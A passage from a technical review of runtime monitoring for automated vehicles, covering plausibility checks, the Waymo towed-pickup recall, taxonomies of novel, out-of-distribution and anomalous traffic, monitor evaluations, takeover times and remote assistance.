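Another penalty measures tilt, because a car's wheels should be on the ground. If φ is the angle between the car's upright axis and a line perpendicular to the ground, the penalty is (1 − cos φ)². It is 0 for a level car, 1 for a car on its side and 4 for a car on its roof.

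The height and tilt tests are meant to remove false detections, but a car that has rolled over is a real obstacle and gets the highest possible tilt penalty. In the published procedure, a detection must pass both tests before the software compares its shape with the lidar measurements, so the software may reject an overturned car before checking the evidence that could confirm it.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) checks a neural network's estimate of a car's position, size and heading against the physics of radar. A physical model uses the estimate to calculate which sides of the car should reflect the radar signal, how strongly, and how many reflections the body and the spinning wheels should produce. The software rotates the estimated car in one-degree steps, up to ten degrees either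 way, and chooses the heading that best matches the measured reflections.

On 1,192 frames, the check reduced the share of headings that were wrong by 5 degrees or more from 23.7% to 15.9%, and it reduced the spread of the errors by 19%. All the frames came from one test car in an indoor hall, so the results may not apply to other vehicles or to busy roads. The check also introduces errors. When given the true heading, it still changed it by 3.35 degrees on average.

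The method always selects the best of its 21 candidates and rescales their scores within each frame. A low score therefore means only that one heading fits better than the others, and it may still fit poorly. Detecting a car that matches none of the candidates would require an additional, absolute threshold.

### Checks on the system's own output

An implausible forecast can come from correct observations. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes such forecasts to noise in the training data and to networks that contain no constraints on how vehicles move. Average accuracy can hide the problem. Prediction models usually produce several forecasts with a probability for each, and Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) warn in *LAMP* that the less likely ones in particular may ignore the layout of the lanes. These forecasts matter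 for safety because a planner may need to prepare for an unlikely manoeuvre.

Software can filter out implausible forecasts after a model has produced them. *Physical Plausibility-aware Trajectory Prediction via Locomotion Embodiment* (2025) rejects predicted pedestrian paths that a human body could not walk. The filter had no access to the person's later path, but when the prediction model had seen only two frames of the person's movement, the rejected forecasts had errors nearly twice as large as the accepted ones.

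The benefit is smaller when the forecasts are already good. *Driving, Fast or Slow* (2026) scores each forecast against a set of logical rules and combines the result with the prediction model's probabilities. In tests with one model, the error in the predicted final position fell by only 0.1% overall, but by 1.5% for buses. Buses are rarer than cars in most recordings, so explicit rules may help most where the model has few training examples.

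The plan to jump over traffic is easier to judge than the hovering car. The developers know how strongly their own vehicle can brake and steer, and they can read the plan from the software without sensor noise. The planner should discard any plan that exceeds the vehicle's limits. *PlanRL* (2026) includes such a check in a driving system that learns by trial and error. Without the check, the system completed fewer routes successfully and got a lower driving score on all three test sets.

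This check removes only plans that the vehicle cannot physically follow. A plan that passes can still be dangerous, such as one that swerves into oncoming traffic.

### What an implausible reading is evidence of

An observation of another road user is harder to interpret, because either the reading or the rule may be wrong. Bayes' rule shows how to weigh the two:

P(error | reading) / P(real | reading) = [P(reading | error) / P(reading | real)] · [P(error) / P(real)].

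If the monitor raises an alarm in every frame that breaks the rule that a car's underside must be close to the road, the first ratio on the right is 1, and only the frequencies of errors and real cases matter. In an invented example, tracking errors make a car appear to be above the road in 1 in 100,000 frames, and a car is truly suspended, for example from a crane, in 1 in a billion. An alarm is then 10,000 times more likely to come from an error than from a suspended car, which is good reason to distrust the reading.

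But the rule also catches cars on transporters. If these appear in 1 of 10,000 frames, the numbers change completely:

| Reason for the alarm | Frames per billion |
|---|---|
| Car suspended from a crane | 1 |
| Tracking error | 10,000 |
| Car on a transporter | 100,000 |

About 91% of the alarms now come from cars that really are above the road. The tracking software is as reliable as before, but when the alarm goes off, the height reading is probably correct and the rule is wrong. Engineers could correct the rule by requiring a car to have either the road or another vehicle beneath it. They could also raise the height limit to four metres, but cars on bridges over the road would trigger the alarm if the monitor treats the ground as a single plane.

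A second sensor makes errors less likely, but an error may still be the more likely explanation. Suppose the engineers have excluded transporters, and the lidar gives the same false height as the camera in 1 of every 1,000 camera errors. Per billion frames, this leaves 10 errors shared by both sensors and one suspended car, so an error is still ten times as likely as a suspended car. If the errors have a common cause, such as a wrong estimate of the ground, the second sensor reduces them even less.

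An implausible reading that persists for several seconds is more likely to be real than one that lasts a tenth of a second, because a tracking error may vanish in the next frame, while a car on a crane will still be there. This does not hold if the error has a lasting cause, such as a misaligned camera.

### The towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the tow truck was improperly driving straight ahead in a central turning lane. The pickup hung at an angle behind it and extended into the next lane, where a driverless Waymo taxi approached from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup.

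Both collisions happened at low relative speeds. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). The company updated its fleet between 20 December and 12 January. In February it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. The Independent's *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall* describes this as Waymo's first recall.

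Waymo says a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. According to the recall report, the pickup's rearmost axle also had a significant steering angle. The pickup faced backwards, so this was its front axle, with the wheels turned to one side.

This explains how it was physically possible for the pickup to travel at an angle. A rolling wheel moves in the direction it points. If the wheels on the road are turned 20 degrees relative to the body, they roll straight ahead when the body sits at 20 degrees to the direction of travel, so the tow truck can pull the pickup in this position without the tyres skidding.

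The motion contradicts only the weaker statement that a vehicle moves along the line of its body. Suppose the pickup was travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with its body at 20 degrees to the road. Software that relied on this statement, even if it allowed for reversing, would predict a sideways movement of 10 · sin 20°, or 3.4 metres, within a second. That is about the width of a lane, so the software could predict that the pickup would soon leave a lane it was still blocking.

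This explanation is possible but not established. Neither of Waymo's accounts describes what the software predicted or how it made the prediction. The regulator's letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), mentions only that the systems may inaccurately predict a towed vehicle's movement. None of the three documents identifies the cars' perception as a cause, so the reported angle was probably correct.

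A plausibility check based on positions alone would have accepted the pickup's motion, because a vehicle moving in a straight line at a constant speed has no acceleration and its path has no curvature. A forecast that extended this motion would also have been correct. A check that compared the direction of travel with the heading would have flagged the pickup. The physical model in the radar method of Engert and colleagues assumes that every car moves in the direction of its heading, which was false for the pickup.

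If a monitor had raised that alarm, how long the mismatch lasted would have helped to interpret it. In the radar tests, 5% of the neural network's headings were wrong by more than 11 degrees, so a 20-degree mismatch in a single frame could easily be an error. The same mismatch in every frame for several seconds is more likely to be real, although an unusual object can also cause repeated errors. The second collision shows that the problem was repeatable, but not whether the fault lay in perception or prediction, because both cars presumably ran the same software.

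The pickup is therefore more like the car on the transporter than the car hovering in mid-air. Its motion was implausible only under a rule that ignores towing, and a monitor that discarded the observation as a tracking error would have removed a real obstacle from the object list. The observation was stronger evidence of an unreliable forecast than of faulty perception, and the two problems call for different responses.

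## How the four categories overlap and what other classifications do

One event can belong to several categories. In Phoenix, the pickup's motion was implausible under a rule that ignores towing, and the tow truck's driving straight in a turning lane was anomalous by traffic law. The pickup's motion may also have been out-of-distribution for Waymo's prediction software, and it was novel if nobody at the company had thought of it.

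Four yes-or-no properties give 16 possible combinations. The DLR group claims in its 2026 abstract that every novelty is out-of-distribution (OOD) and that every implausible observation is an anomaly, which would rule out some of these combinations.

### Nine of sixteen combinations

If every novelty is OOD, traffic can be OOD and novel, OOD but not novel, or neither. The claim that every implausible observation is anomalous also leaves three possibilities: anomalous and implausible, anomalous but not implausible, or neither. Nothing connects the two pairs of properties, so each possibility for one pair can occur with each possibility for the other, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations.

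In the table, OOD refers to the model that predicts other road users' movements, and the norm is traffic law together with elementary physics.

| Novel | OOD | Anomalous | Implausible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | A car keeps its lane in ordinary motorway traffic |
| No | No | Yes | No | A driver tailgates, which experts have described and recordings often contain |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | A car's measured position jumps by a metre between frames, a sensor error that experts have described and recordings often contain |
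| No | Yes | No | No | Three lanes merge into one, which experts have described but no recording contains |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | A driver goes the wrong way, which experts have described but no recording contains |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | A car appears to float above the road, a tracking error that experts have described but no recording contains |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | A police officer waves cars through a red light, which nobody has described or recorded |
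| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A motorcyclist escapes a jam by riding along a tram platform, which nobody has described or recorded |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One lorry appears to drive through another, which nobody has described or recorded |

What the developers need to do depends on the combination. The catalogue already covers the merge, so they only need recordings of it, but they need both recordings and a catalogue entry for the officer.

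### Whether every novelty is out-of-distribution

The claim about novelties fails if the training data contain behaviour that no developer has looked at. Suppose that 100,000 customers' cars each record an hour of driving a day. Someone who watched eight hours of video every working day would need 12,500 working days, or more than fifty years, to see one day's recordings.

Drivers at a narrow junction may customarily stop ten metres before the line so that buses can turn. The recordings could contain thousands of examples of this, and the model could learn to predict it well, even if no developer had ever considered it. The behaviour would then be novel to the developers but in-distribution for the model.

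A small catalogue has the same effect even without a huge data set. In the highway example by Saxena and colleagues, a car 40 metres ahead in the right-hand lane is novel because it matches none of the catalogue's three entries, but any motorway training set will contain many such cars. On the first day of the example, the catalogue is empty and all traffic is novel, so the claim would make all traffic OOD even for a model trained on years of motorway recordings.

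The claim makes more sense as a requirement that every in-distribution situation match at least one catalogue entry. Developers can test this in part by running the novelty monitor on their training recordings. Each "novel" verdict is a counterexample, which they can remove by writing an entry or by deleting the recording and retraining the model. However, the test covers only recorded situations, and a vague catalogue passes it too easily. A catalogue with the single entry "the vehicle is on a road" would meet the requirement but make the monitor useless.

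Counting everything developers chose to train on as considered would make the claim true by definition. The catalogue would then no longer represent what developers have considered, because the custom at the junction would count as considered although no entry describes it.

The claim also has to specify a model. An officer waving traffic through a red light may be in-distribution for a pedestrian detector trained on images of thousands of people in uniform, but OOD for a prediction model whose training data contains no traffic moving on a red light. A more cautious claim would be that every novelty is OOD for at least one of the vehicle's models.

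### Whether every implausible observation is anomalous

Whether the claim about implausible observations is true depends on the norm. Traffic law regulates matters such as speed, distance and direction of travel. If the object list shows a car five metres above its lane, travelling at the speed limit and a safe distance from the car in front, the car complies with these rules.

If "anomalous" means statistically rare, an implausible observation can be too common to be anomalous. In the Argoverse 2 recordings that Baden and colleagues examined, 11% of the paths exceeded a physical limit on acceleration, apparently because of sensor noise. If engineers classify only the rarest 1% of paths as anomalous, at most one in eleven of these implausible paths can count as anomalous.

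A customary norm fits the claim better, because drivers expect one another's cars to stay on the ground. In general, the claim holds for a norm N and a body of knowledge K if every observation that passes N is also consistent with K. Engineers can guarantee this by adding K to N, as in the table of nine combinations. An "anomalous" verdict could then mean either that a driver broke the law or that a sensor failed.

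### What a catalogue update is supposed to achieve

The abstract also states that, after a catalogue update, nominal (non-anomalous), plausible and in-distribution situations are not novel. Read strictly, this means that the catalogue of known situations must contain every situation that is nominal, plausible or in-distribution, so anything outside it is anomalous, implausible and OOD.

This leaves seven combinations. All six without novelty remain, but the only one of the three with novelty to remain is the lorry that appears to drive through another. The officer and the motorcyclist drop out because both are plausible. But the officer is the abstract's example of a novelty, so the strict reading cannot be the intended one.

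The strict reading would also defeat the purpose of the 2025 monitor. A catalogue of everything plausible would have to cover everything that can physically happen on a road. A vehicle sent out to record new traffic would then record only observations that contradict physics, most of which are probably sensor errors.

Under a weaker reading, a situation is not novel after an update if it is nominal, plausible *and* in-distribution. This avoids the conflict because the officer can still be novel, given that the scene is OOD. All nine combinations remain possible, since the claim that every novelty is OOD already excludes everything the weaker reading would exclude.

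The weaker reading becomes useful if the DLR group gives up that claim. Novelty and OOD can then combine in four ways instead of three, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 combinations. The weaker reading excludes only traffic that is novel but has none of the other three properties, which leaves 11. The custom of stopping early for buses is an example of the excluded combination, because it is lawful, physically possible and common in the recordings. On this reading, the remark describes a goal for the experts, who have to find such behaviour in the training data and add it to the catalogue.

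### Corner cases sorted by danger

Much of the older literature uses "corner case" for rare and difficult situations. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) defines a corner case as an unpredictable, relevant object in a relevant location. None of the DLR group's four definitions uses relevance as a criterion.

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, adopt this definition and arrange corner cases on five levels, ordered by how difficult they should be to detect. The levels are pixels (a leaf on the windscreen), domains (heavy snow), objects (a bear in the street), scenes (a fallen tree) and scenarios, which unfold over time. Two properties determine the name of a scenario:

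| | Potentially dangerous | Not potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Risky: overtaking a cyclist | Not a corner case |
| Not seen in training | Anomalous: a person steps out from behind a parked trailer | Novel: joining a motorway |

"Anomalous" and "novel" scenarios therefore differ only in their potential for a collision. If the training data contain no motorway entries, Breitenstein and colleagues would call joining a motorway novel. The DLR group would call it OOD but hardly novel, because any developer of a motorway system will have thought of it. The DLR group would also not necessarily call the behaviour of the person behind the trailer anomalous, because that person may not have broken any rule.

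Distinguishing scenarios by danger helps developers decide which unfamiliar ones to study first. This is harder to do in a moving vehicle, because the potential for a collision depends on what happens next, and forecasts are least reliable in scenarios the model has never seen. Breitenstein and colleagues describe one novel scenario, an unfamiliar railway crossing with open gates, as safe to cross. A vehicle can classify the crossing as safe only by assuming that the gates are working.

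### Corner cases sorted by cause

*Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) defines a corner case among recorded paths as one that is highly relevant and usually very rare and anomalous. It defines a novelty as a cluster of anomalies, so the distinction between the two doesn't depend on danger. One driver who cuts across a petrol station to avoid a queue would be an anomaly, and dozens doing so in the same place would be a novelty.

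Their classification sorts behaviour into 31 categories by its cause and the data an observer needs to recognise it. It separates cases that all count as anomalous under a safe-distance rule. For example, a car may come too close to the one in front because its driver tolerates the risk or brakes too weakly, or because its brakes have failed. The cause matters for a forecast because a tailgater can still stop, unlike a car without brakes.

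However, an outside observer often cannot determine the cause. Rösch and colleagues discuss a driver who is dazzled by the low winter sun and fails to yield to another car. The cause could be the light, inattention or a willingness to take risks. They suggest that assigning several categories may be better than choosing one.

Classifying by the data required is more directly useful for designing monitors. A car that runs a red light can follow the same path as one that crosses on green, so a monitor needs the state of the light to tell them apart. Rösch and colleagues also examined 13 hours of recordings from a junction in Braunschweig, where several drivers made U-turns despite a sign prohibiting them. They detected U-turns by checking whether a path crossed virtual lines at both the entry and the exit of the junction. They attribute the example they show to a lack of knowledge, but one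 cannot tell from a path whether a driver missed the sign or ignored it.

### Corner cases defined by the training data

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* rejects classification by example. It defines a new observation x with the correct label y as a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. Its *semantic* and *co-variate* corner cases follow the two kinds of distribution shift with the same names. A semantic one, such as an unknown animal, usually affects only part of the image, and a co-variate one, such as fog, affects all of it.

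The paper objects that *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021), a review of languages for describing such cases, defines a traffic jam as an anomaly. It says that existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. (A Level 3 system drives by itself under limited conditions, and a person must take over when alerted.) Breitenstein and colleagues also list a rush-hour jam as an anomaly, because it contains familiar objects in an unusual quantity.

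The objection is correct that calling a jam an "anomaly" does not show whether a given model can cope with it. A model trained only on jams may cope well with them and badly with fast, open traffic. However, the DLR group's terms can describe a jam that is unusual among all hours of driving but familiar to one model. Such a jam is anomalous by a statistical norm and in-distribution for that model.

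A definition based only on training data also has a drawback, because a case stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training set. A child running out from behind a parked car is just as dangerous after the model has been trained on a thousand examples. The paper acknowledges that some cases require the vehicle to behave differently, for example by driving slowly past parked cars, and it leaves sequences over time to future work.

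### ODD, OOD and out-of-model-scope

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, classify monitors by the threat they address:

- An ODD monitor rejects inputs from outside the operational design domain.
- An OOD monitor rejects inputs that are inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. It examines only the input or related sensor data, never the model's response.
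- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of a mistake in the model's internal values or its output.

Under this division, Guo and Su's CUSUM monitors are out-of-model-scope monitors, and so are some plausibility checks, such as those for objects that suddenly appear or disappear.

Dario and colleagues place the training distribution inside the ODD, although they acknowledge that training data can come from outside it. In the data set they used, 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) met their definition of the ODD, and they removed the rest before training. The DLR group could similarly make its claim about novelties true of the training recordings by removing every recording that no catalogue entry covers.

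Their experiment on aircraft landing shows how the three kinds of monitor work together. A neural network has to find the runway in a camera image. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the permitted ranges. The OOD monitor measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor compares values from the network's last layer before the output with those recorded during correct detections.

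The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, meaning it missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported a false one. In each row of the table, the first three figures are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
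|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But rejecting images at random would also find errors in about 20% of those rejected. The ODD and OOD monitors barely exceeded this rate, and only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better. Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41%.

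The results changed when the researchers altered the images with noise, blur, fog or brightness. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected every image and so caught every error, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about one error in seventeen, probably because noise disturbs the internal values it relies on, as Dario and colleagues also suggest. In the heaviest fog, the network was still correct on 70.7% of the images, but the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of these too. Dario and colleagues consider the number of unnecessary rejections too high for safety-critical systems.

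Even "out-of-model-scope" has more than one meaning. Dario and colleagues, like Guérin and colleagues, use it for any input that the model gets wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) use it for an input in which the model has not found enough features relevant to its task. They split the network's internal values into 512 components, some related to the runway and others to the style of the image, such as haze or colour.

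A classifier using 34 of these components reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set. Valentin and colleagues define the model's scope so that an image can be within it even if the network recognises the runway's edges but misplaces a corner, whereas Dario and colleagues' definition excludes the image if that error is large enough.

### The same events under different classifications

The table applies the classifications to the same events to show what each can express. It omits Rösch and colleagues' classification because its categories depend on causes that the event descriptions don't give.

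| Event | DLR group | Breitenstein and colleagues | *A Machine Learning Perspective* | Dario and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A merge that experts have described but no recording contains | OOD | Novel, if harmless | Left to future work on sequences | OOD |
| An officer's gesture that nobody has described or recorded | Novel and OOD | Novel, if harmless | Left to future work on sequences | OOD |
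| Overtaking a cyclist, as in many recordings | None | Risky | Not a corner case | No threat, unless the model errs |
| A lawful cut-in, common in training, that the model forecasts wrongly | None | Risky | Not a corner case | Error within the training distribution |
| A floating car that the detector reports from an ordinary image | Implausible and anomalous | Not a corner case | Not a corner case | Error within the training distribution |
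| Fog thicker than the ODD allows and absent from training | OOD | Domain shift | Co-variate corner case | ODD violation |

Only the DLR group's scheme distinguishes the officer from the merge, because only it records whether people have considered an event. It is also the only one with a separate category for contradictions with knowledge of the world. But it has no category for a wrong forecast in familiar traffic, which Dario and colleagues treat as a separate threat, and its four categories don't indicate whether the vehicle has left its ODD.

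Dario and colleagues have no category for breaches of a norm. A wrong-way driver is not a threat in their sense if the model recognises and forecasts the driver correctly and the road is within the ODD. *A Machine Learning Perspective* has the simplest definition and shows developers which cases more data could resolve, but it cannot represent danger in familiar traffic. Breitenstein and colleagues can represent such danger because they have a category for risky scenarios.

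### Danger is a separate property

None of the DLR group's four categories by itself implies danger. Rösch and colleagues' example of an anomaly is a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a reaction time of one second needs about 28 metres to stop. It can stop easily if she is 200 metres ahead. At 20 metres her behaviour is just as anomalous, but the car will hit her unless it can steer around her.

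Novel behaviour can also be harmless, like the custom of stopping early for buses. But plates of ice on a lorry are novel too if no developer has thought of them, and they can kill someone in a following car. An implausible reading may be a false detection above the opposite carriageway, which does not affect the vehicle, or it may come from a real obstacle, like the pickup in Phoenix.

In tests reported in *A Machine Learning Perspective*, the same OOD images were a problem for one obstacle-detection model but not for another. The researchers ran both models on the foggy version of the Lost & Found images. In the thickest fog, an OOD detector separated foggy images from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.88. One model's average precision fell from 0.56 to 0.50 in this fog, while the other's rose from 0.67 to 0.70.

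Danger can also arise when none of the four categories applies. For example, a car lawfully overtakes a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane, and the cyclist swerves around a pothole. Experts have described this situation, the recordings contain it, no rule forbids it and it is physically possible. A monitor that reported only the four categories would raise no alarm, even if the car was about to hit the cyclist.

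## What explanation, human takeover and a minimum risk manoeuvre each require

An alarm helps only if the vehicle can respond in the time and space that remain. If the vehicle keeps driving and explains its behaviour, its software must still be able to handle the traffic. A human takeover requires a person who can understand the situation quickly enough. A minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM) requires a place where stopping is less dangerous than continuing.

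### Explaining and driving on

*Context-aware, Ante-hoc Explanations of Driving Behaviour* (Grundt, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) proposes ante-hoc explanations, which tell passengers about a manoeuvre before it begins. The paper is by the DLR researchers behind the novelty monitor and uses the same visual language as the monitor's catalogue, Traffic Sequence Charts. Engineers use the charts to describe a context and the manoeuvre that belongs to it. While the vehicle drives, a runtime monitor recognises the context and the system presents the matching explanation.

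For overtaking, the context might be a slower lorry ahead and a free lane on the left, and the display might show a message that the car is about to pass the lorry. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the lorry at 80 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by about 5.6 metres every second. To give passengers three seconds' notice, the monitor has to detect this context while the gap is still about 17 metres longer than it will be when the car pulls out. An emergency swerve leaves no time for advance notice, so any explanation has to come afterwards.

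Grundt and colleagues call a manoeuvre *expectable* if the system's explanation model permits it, and *unexpectable* otherwise. The terms don't describe what a passenger expects, so a nervous passenger may find an expectable manoeuvre alarming. They argue that both kinds deserve an explanation, expectable manoeuvres to build confidence that the vehicle works reliably and unexpectable ones to preserve trust when safety is at stake.

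Like the catalogue, the method is limited because engineers have to describe each context in advance. If the traffic situation matches none of these contexts, the system has no prepared explanation and can only tell passengers that the situation is unfamiliar. A demonstration in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre indicates that the monitor can recognise a context, but it does not show how passengers respond to the message.

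Experiments suggest that the content and timing of an explanation both matter. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 drivers in a simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself. Messages that described only what the car was doing made people drive worse. Drivers preferred messages that gave the reason, such as an obstacle ahead. Combining the two produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues found that people trusted an automated vehicle more when it explained an action beforehand than afterwards.

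Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018), in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, studied explanations of takeover requests. Forty people in a driving simulator had to take control from an automated car, and some received an explanation afterwards. These drivers felt they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better, but they did not trust or accept the automation more. An explanation given after a takeover also cannot improve that takeover.

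Newer work at DLR concerns passengers who have no controls. Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User Transparency of a Vehicle's Driving Behavior*, design displays for passengers during an MRM. A related poster by Brandt and co-workers compares displays for use while a remote assistant is helping the vehicle. DLR's own summary of such studies, *Transparency in highly automated shuttles* (2025), reports that targeted information about safety manoeuvres increased passengers' understanding and improved their experience. These passengers only had to wait, so the finding provides little evidence about drivers who must act within seconds.

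None of these explanations changes what the vehicle does. If the prediction software has misjudged who will give way at a merge, passengers who fully understand the car's plan may still have an accident.

### Handing over to the person in the car

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the person in the driver's seat does something else. It originally allowed them to drive at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". It continues to drive after the demand and must intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must start a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

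Ten seconds is far too long for a wrong-way driver. Two cars that approach each other at 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, close at 72.2 m/s. If the automated car detects the other one at a distance of 300 metres, the time left is

300 / 72.2 = 4.2 seconds.

Ten seconds of warning would require an alert when the cars are 722 metres apart. If the automated car immediately brakes at 4 m/s², this only delays the moment the cars meet from 4.2 to 4.8 seconds, and the automated car is still travelling at about 61 km/h.

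Drivers can sometimes take over within 4 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or another device, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

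The average is low partly because the experiments required drivers to respond urgently. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control without time pressure. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. A system designed around the average would give many drivers too little time to take over.

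Even a quick takeover may come too late. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take over from the automated car has 1.5 seconds left before meeting the wrong-way driver, who is then about 105 metres away. Moving 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane takes 2.8 seconds within the comfort limits that Mammen and colleagues used for generated manoeuvres. The automated car could complete this lane change in time if it began at once and the next lane was free, but the human driver could do so only by swerving much more harshly.

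Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, rather than relying on the driver. It defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it. The transition demand suits events that the system can foresee, such as the end of the motorway or roadworks shown on its map.

Takeover time also measures only how soon a person starts to act, and they may drive poorly at first. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster but generally drove worse. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control. All four studies come from before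 2020 and rely largely on simulators, where drivers' mistakes put nobody in physical danger.

Regulators are still deciding how a system should establish that a person is ready. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a wider regulation on automated driving, number 185. It distinguishes between systems that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must be available to take over, and systems that do not. In September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the handover, according to summaries listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026):

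- The user must be physically able to reach the controls, look at the relevant parts of the scene and have responded appropriately to the handover.
- The vehicle must suspend activities it offers only during automated driving, such as films on its own screen, when the handover begins.
- The system must reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and may increase it again if the vehicle responds unsafely.
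- The system must carry out a fallback manoeuvre instead of a handover if too little time remains.

The last proposal deals directly with the wrong-way driver. It would require the system to estimate how much time it has, which is difficult when the alarm concerns traffic that its prediction software cannot forecast. These are proposals for the next version of the rules, not requirements in the version the forum adopted.

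### Remote driving and remote assistance

The passengers in a robotaxi may all be unable to drive, so any human help has to come from outside the vehicle. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed in October 2026 to sort such help into four kinds. Remote termination switches off an automated driving feature, and remote fleet management means observing vehicles without driving them. The other two are remote driving and remote assistance.

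Remote driving depends heavily on the radio connection. If transmitting the video and the steering commands takes 0.3 seconds in total, the car travels 4.2 metres during that delay at 50 km/h and 10.8 metres at 130 km/h. The remote driver also has to understand the scene before responding, just like a driver in the car. If a wrong-way driver is 4 seconds away, remote driving is therefore even less promising than a takeover by somebody in the driver's seat.

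Remote assistance can work with longer delays because the system keeps control. It suits a car that has already stopped or is moving slowly, such as one waiting at a red light while a police officer waves. Under draft guidance on the new UN regulation, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the automated driving system must have strategies to detect and follow instructions from police and other "road safety agents". Manufacturers may also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the vehicle.

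According to *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), operators who provide this help have to understand the situation inside and outside the vehicle, find out why it stopped and choose a safe way to continue. Most of their information comes from the vehicle's sensors, which is a problem if those sensors caused the stop. Operators may also spend long periods with little to do and then suddenly face several vehicles at once, a change that Kröger and Brettin expect to cause errors.

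A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested remote assistance on a large scale. Traffic lights went dark in many parts of the city, and some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and blocked the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening. The company explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to continue. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, though this figure does not show how many cars got stuck or for how long. They sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

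To see how quickly such a backlog can grow, suppose a company has 600 cars and ten remote assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. If each car normally needs help once every two hours, the company receives 300 requests an hour. Answering them takes 2.5 hours of work, so the ten assistants are each busy about a quarter of the time on average.

During a power cut, each car might need help after every five minutes of driving. Ten assistants can answer 20 requests a minute, so they need 30 minutes to help all 600 cars once. Each car then drives for five minutes and stands still for 25, so about 500 of the 600 cars are stationary at any moment. The company would need at least 55 assistants to answer every request without a queue.

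The number of assistants is therefore adequate only if the cars' problems are independent of one another. A power cut, a sudden snowstorm or a software error can affect the whole fleet at once, and a power cut may also weaken the mobile network that carries the requests. After the outage, Waymo said it would tell its cars about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests caused by power cuts but not those caused by other shared problems.

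### How and where a vehicle stops

Different MRM endpoints require different things of the vehicle. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts fallbacks by how they end. A *fail-safe* system brings the vehicle to a standstill. A *fail-degraded* system continues with reduced performance, for example to pull onto the shoulder. A *fail-operational* system has enough duplicate or alternative equipment to continue at full performance.

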